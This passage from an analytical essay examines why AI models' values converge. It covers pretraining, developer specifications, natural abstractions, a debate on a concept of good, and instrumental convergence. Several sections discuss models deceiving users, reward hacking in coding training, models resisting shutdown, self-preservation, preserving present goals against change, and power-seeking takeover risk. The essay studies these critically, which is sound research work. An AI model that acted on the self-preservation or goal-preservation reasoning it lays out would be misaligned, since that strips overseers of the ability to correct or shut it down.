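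None of these experiments measures how similar several companies' models are before and after post-training. Bhatia's team leaves the separate contribution of pretraining to future work, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compares five ways of post-training a model, does not score the base models. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining and post-training both affect values, but it does not support the claim that pretraining is the main cause of convergence.

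### Shared targets

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. Han's team thinks this training explains why most of its 44 models favoured benevolence over power. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives another example, in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and three values appeared in most of each model's nine runs. One was honesty, which almost any company would want in an assistant.

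The companies publish some of these targets. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, and it published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
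|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Generally comes first when aims conflict, because a model's values may be flawed | Applies to everything the model does |
| Firm limits | Fixed rules for some high-stakes cases | Boundaries set by OpenAI |
| Cases the rules do not cover | Explains its reasons so that the model can apply them | Expects the model to use judgement |
| Main order of priority | Oversight, ethics, the company's guidelines, then helpfulness | Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and instructions are usually the best guide to it |

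Both documents ask models to accept human oversight, stay within fixed limits and use judgement elsewhere. If Claude and GPT models behave alike on these points, the simplest explanation is that both companies selected for that behaviour. The similarity would be weak evidence about the structure of the world, and a developer with other aims could train a model to behave differently.

The documents differ more when a request is allowed but ethically doubtful. Anthropic's order of priority puts ethics ahead of helpfulness, while OpenAI's starts from what the person wants. The stress tests found a difference in the same direction, with Claude's responses emphasizing ethical responsibility and those of OpenAI's models emphasizing efficiency. But the tests were run in 2025, so the 2026 documents cannot have caused that difference. Researchers could repeat the tests on newer models and check whether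 the differences are largest where the documents disagree.

Models trained toward the same target can still behave differently. In the stress tests, OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, although the company's 2025 Model Spec applied to all five. For 5.1% of a sample of these requests, judges either found fault with all five answers or could not decide whether they complied, compared with 1.1% for requests in general. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues traced many of the problems to contradictory or vague principles in the document. A shared target therefore seems most likely to make models alike where its instructions are clear.

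Once a company publishes its specification, that target can also become a common source, because other developers can copy it and crawlers can add it to the text that later models train on.

### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary pretraining data and post-training targets independently and give every model the same tests. No published study described here does this.

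One corpus could contain text by Chinese writers and the other text by English-speaking writers, both from before 2022 to keep out most chatbot-written text. The researchers would remove translations and quotations of the same works. They would then train ten base models, five on each corpus, with the same architecture, size and optimiser but a different seed for each model.

They would then post-train a copy of each base model towards each of two targets. One target might favour caution and the other individual choice, but both would include giving clear and useful answers. People would write all the training examples so that the models could not pick up preferences from an existing model. Including the base models, there would be 30 models to compare.

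The researchers would give every model the same tests of stated preferences, dilemmas and conduct, in both languages and with and without a neutral option. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers would also measure the probability each model assigns to different endings of the same text. They would then correct for each model's consistency and compare the results with people's results on the same tests.

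| Result | Most likely cause of the similarity |
|---|---|
| Base models are alike across both corpora, and remain so after either kind of post-training | Regularities found in all human writing, or the shared architecture |
| Models are alike only if they learned from the same corpus | A common source |
| Models are alike only if they had the same post-training target | Shared targets |
| The similarity disappears with a neutral option or another format | An artefact of measurement |

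If the first result appeared, the researchers would repeat part of the experiment with another architecture. Bhatia's study already includes a small version of the post-training half, with two model families and two sets of examples. Pretraining on separate corpora is the expensive part, although models with a few billion parameters might be enough for a first test.

Even a strong similarity between base models would not show whether goodness is a category that any capable learner would discover or only one that human beings share. Chinese and English writers all have parents, fear injury and depend on other people, so the similarity could come from those shared experiences.

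## What the cause of convergence implies for predicting AI values

Suppose every leading model today tells users unwelcome truths, for example, that their business plan will probably fail. Whether the next model will do the same depends on why the current ones do.

World structure could favour honesty if any agent that deals repeatedly with others does better when they trust it. The models could also have picked up honesty from a common source, such as web pages that praise frank advice. Constraint might contribute if it is simpler for a network to report what it represents than to maintain a second, false version. Developers may have rewarded honest answers because customers want them. The similarity could also be an artefact of a questionnaire on which honesty is obviously the right answer.

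Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens when something changes:

| Cause of the shared value | New training data | New architecture | New training pressure | New developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World structure | Persists if the data still cover the relevant facts | Persists | Persists if the new tasks still depend on those facts | Persists |
| Common source | Disappears if the source is gone | Persists | May weaken | Persists only if the developer uses the same source |
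| Constraint | Mostly persists | May disappear | Mostly persists | Persists if the design is the same |
| Shared targets | Mostly persists | Persists | Disappears if the target changes | Persists only if the developer wants the same behaviour |
| Artefact | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

If both causes contribute, AI systems could converge in some respects and not others. For example, models might learn the concept of honesty because of how the world is, but act honestly because developers reward it. A company with other aims could then build a model that understands honesty well but lies.

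Some people in the industry think only the data matter. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI engineer who concluded, after training many models, that almost any large enough network trained for long enough on the same dataset ends up at the same point. If so, we could ignore the architecture column and track only who trains on what. A small counterexample is the LSTM that learned no usable last digits when trained on the same text as a transformer that did learn them. The engineer's remark is also compatible with shared targets, since the examples developers use in post-training are data too.

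### Ten models or one lineage

The number of separate lineages matters far more than the number of models. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten models share a value that arises in each lineage with probability 0.95 if the world favours it and 0.5 if it does not.

If the ten models come from ten separate lineages, the evidence favours the world as the cause by (0.95 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should be 99.8% confident that the world is the cause. If all ten models descend from one lineage, the value arose only once, so the evidence favours the world by just 1.9 to 1, and the same person should be 66% confident. If one of the ten separate lineages lacked the value, the 613 to 1 odds would fall to 32 to 1.

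The figure of 0.5 is too low for language models, because they all learned from human writing. Suppose that human writing would produce the value in 90% of lineages even if the world did not favour it. Ten lineages that shared the value would then give odds of only (0.95 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰, or 1.7 to 1. A single model that had the value without learning from human writing would be slightly stronger evidence than all ten, if 0.5 was still the right figure for it.

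Nobody knows the real probabilities or how many separate lineages the leading models represent. The effective number of models, calculated from their shared errors, can't supply these numbers because it measures how much averaging across models helps.

### Natural abstractions

An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. The temperature of a gas, for example, is one number that replaces a description of its molecules. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain abstractions.

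If the hypothesis is true of the concepts that human values depend on, it makes AI safer. *Convergence of abstractions* explains that people's values involve concepts such as pain and freedom, so an AI needs accurate versions of them to act on those values. If the environment largely determines such concepts, a capable AI will probably learn them anyway, and developers only have to direct it towards them. The essay says this is far from a sufficient plan, because building an AI that pursues a chosen concept is a separate problem.

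*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared abstractions come almost entirely from similarities between the systems. In its example, two agents flip the colours of squares on a six-by-six grid. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both have to use short programs, so they can't store a separate rule for every square. The first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle", even though only their goals differ and the grid is the same.

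One commenter replied that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to predict the other and would therefore learn its concepts. Another argued that the agents' goals are too narrow for a fair test of the hypothesis, which on this reading concerns systems that can do many kinds of task. People cannot see radio waves or infrared light, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. A system could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

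That commenter also said it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable, general-purpose systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. This makes the hypothesis testable, but today's language models are a poor test because they have so much in common.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the post about sharks and hooves, offered a weaker alternative in *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* (May 2026). Kulveit accepts that learners converge when they face similar data and pressures, but argues that this may only show what learners of that kind do, and doesn't show that the concept they converge on belongs to the world.

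Language models agree on base ten, for example, because people count that way. This matters for Wentworth's research programme, since *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes looking inside networks to learn about natural abstractions in the world. However, Kulveit's argument weakens as the learners become less alike. Models of molecules with different architectures and data still recover the groups of the periodic table, and "similar learners" explains that result less convincingly.

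A commenter on Kulveit's post made a related objection. Almost every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If these two pressures are enough to produce a concept, there may be little practical difference between a convergent abstraction and a natural one. The difference would matter only for concepts that need some further pressure, and the commenter guessed that the human concept of good is one of these.

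Other commenters disagreed about whether nature sorts things into groups at all. Two colours can be close together when described by their red, green and blue content but far apart when described by hue and lightness. Two learners might therefore form the same groups only because they measure the same things. Others replied that some structure remains when the description changes. For example, dots that come from two sources are still a mixture of two sources after the picture is stretched or bent. This is right as long as the new description keeps all the information, but an animal's senses and a camera each discard a great deal.

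Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 has led some people to think that AI systems can learn a general concept of good through training. For Kulveit, the practical question is whether that concept would still match ours when a powerful system optimises for it. If the concept is natural, giving AI systems more responsibility is safer, and forcing them back to narrow human goals might do harm. If it is only convergent, it may match ours in familiar cases but fail under that optimisation, much like an ordinary image classifier's concept of an apple. Kulveit does not claim to know which is true.

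### A dispute about the concept of good

In 2026, Gabriel Alfour and davidad debated in *Dialogue* whether there is a natural abstraction of good. Alfour wants to slow AI development, and davidad runs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA.

In davidad's view, models began to grasp such a concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become generally capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including good, and make them more coherent. He concedes that models still often deceive their users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. He argues that such a student will make different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and will improve faster with practice.

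Alfour argues that neither people nor models have discovered such a concept. Human morals work reasonably well in familiar situations and fail badly outside them, and models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. If people had discovered what good is, they could say which of two constitutions is better, or what someone with power over everyone else should do.

The two also disagree about evidence. According to davidad, standard question-and-answer tests do not capture the concept at all, but a person with more than 1,000 hours of experience with models can judge a new one fairly well in about two hours. His own confidence returned after he talked to models about the subject. Alfour distrusts this method because long conversations with anything change a person's associations and sense of what is plausible. This objection is serious because such conversations could convince someone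 whether or not the models had understood anything.

*Dialogue* does contain some evidence that each would accept. Alfour would give weight to a study that put models in many realistic moral situations and recorded whether they acted well, or to the agreement of people whom both men regarded as moral experts. To accept that good is a natural abstraction, he would want to see progress of the following kinds:

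- People reliably solve coordination problems, including the failures of present voting systems.
- They work out how to raise and educate children well.
- Lasting disputes, such as those over abortion and prisons, get solutions that become common knowledge without mass persuasion by AI.
- Someone divides morality into clear parts in a way that makes sense to most moral experts.

davidad cites his own conversations, comparisons between successive versions of a model, and research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. He takes this as a sign that models have a general concept of good and bad. His most testable claim is that confusion over the classic moral dilemmas will largely disappear by 2032. If it doesn't, that should count against his view.

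None of this evidence would settle why models share a concept. Alfour's list mostly measures moral and political progress, which could stall even if every model understood good perfectly. The evidence davidad cites can't show whether any capable mind would find the concept or whether models inherited it from human writing. A commenter on *Dialogue* proposed testing this more directly by checking whether a model's moral views follow the dominant opinion in the language of the question. The commenter reported that early DeepSeek models moralised more about drug use when asked in Russian. If this pattern were common, it would suggest that the models' moral views have a shared source.

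In a second exchange, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad tells Vals that human writing matters a great deal to whether an AI system learns a concept of good. He gives AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as an example of a capable system with no morality at all. He thinks it would be almost impossible to reach a concept of good by starting from random weights and training on rewards alone, whereas a model that has first learned from all of human literature starts close to it. His optimism therefore applies to one very large lineage, the systems that learn from people, and gives little reason to expect good values from a system trained some other way.

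### Would reflection lead to the same morality?

The convergent morality thesis holds that minds with different starting points would reach the same moral views if they reflected carefully enough. The usual argument for it is that reflection has often changed people's moral opinions in a consistent direction, for example against slavery. If people who reason from different traditions keep reaching similar conclusions, perhaps other minds would too.

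Vals objected that people still disagree about ethics. In reply, davidad pointed out that physicists disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement disproves convergence, but it is weaker as evidence for convergence, because physicists have settled many earlier disputes by experiment and it isn't clear what the moral equivalent would be.

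Even if there are moral facts, something has to lead minds towards them. The mechanism davidad proposes is highly speculative. He supposes that minds in many possible universes choose which other worlds to simulate, and coordinate without communicating by settling on the most obvious policy, as two friends separated in a city might both go to the main station. Ethics is then whatever the largest coalition formed in this way favours. Because its members can't force one another to do anything, the policy has to benefit all of them, and because a larger coalition is stronger, it has to welcome many kinds of mind. A commenter called the theory a promissory note and asked whether the coalition's preferences would be compatible with human flourishing. Until someone answers that question, the theory is a weak basis for predicting what an AI will value.

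The main objection to the thesis comes from the social origins of human morality. A commenter on *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* described moral instincts as adaptations of an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Every human culture inherited those instincts, so we should expect similar morals across cultures. Intelligent insects that lived like ants, with sterile workers serving a queen, might reach different moral conclusions however carefully they reflected.

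Another commenter replied that instincts differ from concepts. People are by instinct neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless, yet they have concepts of both. The ants might understand human fairness without caring about it. Different minds could then still share a concept of fairness, but the convergent morality thesis also requires them to endorse the same conclusions.

Human cultures agree because they come from a single biological lineage, and language models share in that history by learning from human writing. Their agreement with us, or with one another, therefore adds little evidence about minds in general. It may still be good news for the near future, because a model can learn what humans have written without having evolved as a social primate.

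Different minds may also converge on parts of morality. Any agents that trade with one another have reason to keep promises, whatever their biology, but special concern for one's own children may depend on being an animal that raises them. If so, reflection could lead different minds to agree about keeping promises while they still differ about favoring their own children.

Kulveit and davidad make opposite predictions about what reflection does to AI systems, which is partly an empirical question. According to davidad, models that help to improve their own training will move closer to the good, so he favours faster self-improvement, although he still puts the risk at 5–8% and calls that unacceptable. Kulveit worries that strong optimisation will expose differences that ordinary use hides. Researchers could test this by letting models from separate lineages revise their own values over many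 rounds, then checking whether the models became more alike and whether they behaved better or worse in unfamiliar situations. Greater similarity alone would not show that the models' values had improved, since models with a common source could also share its mistakes.

### Understanding good and acting on it

People arguing about AI values often merge three claims: that capable systems share a concept of good, that this concept guides what they do, and that they all pursue certain useful things, such as resources, whatever else they want. Any of these could be true without the others. A swindler needs a fairly accurate idea of honesty to imitate it but isn't guided by it, and a charity and a criminal gang both need money though their aims differ.

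Most of the evidence for a natural concept of good concerns the first claim. A commenter on *Dialogue* accepted that models were getting better at understanding good but objected that they might not care about it. In the dilemma experiments, models' choices similarly differed from the values they professed.

In emergent misalignment, narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, so the model probably has a broad concept of good and bad. But the same result shows that a small amount of training can change whether the model acts on the good or the bad side of that concept. It therefore supports davidad on the first claim and should worry anyone who relies on the second.

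In the exchange with Vals, davidad distinguishes between learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to prevent that. He thinks current models have learned the concept but do not act on it robustly. He partly blames reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which can reward cheating, and considers OpenAI's o3, whose training relied heavily on automatically checked rewards, further from good values than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If he is right, though, a developer who changed the training rewards could lose a model's good behaviour even though the model kept the concept.

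### Goals that are useful for almost anything

The third claim is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Some things help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals should all tend to seek them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π could use more computers and would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

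When an agent's goals take time and resources, plans that keep it running and well supplied succeed more often. An agent that compares plans will therefore tend to choose them, and training that rewards success will tend to favour agents that do. If this argument is correct, agents with such goals should tend to keep themselves running and hold on to resources even if the data, architecture or developer changes.

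Evidence from language models is hard to interpret because the same behavior can come from reasoning about a goal or from imitating training data. A model that resists being switched off may have worked out that staying on serves its goal, or it may be imitating the many stories in which robots resist shutdown. Models trained on the same stories could all pick up the behavior by imitation, but this explanation would not apply to a system that had never learned from such stories.

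*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also identifies a gap in the argument. Self-preservation may help with one goal without helping the agent overall, because agents usually have several goals. For example, a delivery robot might value delivering a parcel at 1 and obeying an order to stop at 3. If someone orders it to stop, resisting raises its chance of delivering the parcel from 0 to 0.9. By resisting, the robot gains 0.9 but loses 3, so it should stop. To predict what an agent will do, one has to know all its goals and how much weight each has.

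*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from AI needs a particularly strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, in which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. It finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this version. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the standard accounts of promotion do not support the frightening conclusion.

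*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses formal decision theory to partly defend the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory is more useful than a fleet of ships to an agent that wants to cure diseases, but less useful to one that wants to move cargo. This difficulty shrinks for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since control over almost everything would include both the laboratory and the ships. Instrumental convergence may therefore be a poor guide to today's assistants but a better one to the systems people fear most.

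Goal preservation, one of the items on the list, faces a separate objection. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. For example, someone who stops wanting to run a marathon can give up training without violating this requirement.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reply was that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

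V₀(state at time 1) + V₀(state at time 2) + …

where V₀ stands for the values it has now. If it now values clean rivers, it will expect a future self that has stopped caring to leave them dirtier, so it has a reason today to prevent the change. The reply adds that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a little like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not.

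This answers the objection for agents of that kind, but it means that goal preservation doesn't follow from rationality alone and depends partly on which agents developers build. If developers could build useful agents that judged each future state by the values they would hold at the time, those agents would not have this particular reason to resist a change of goals.
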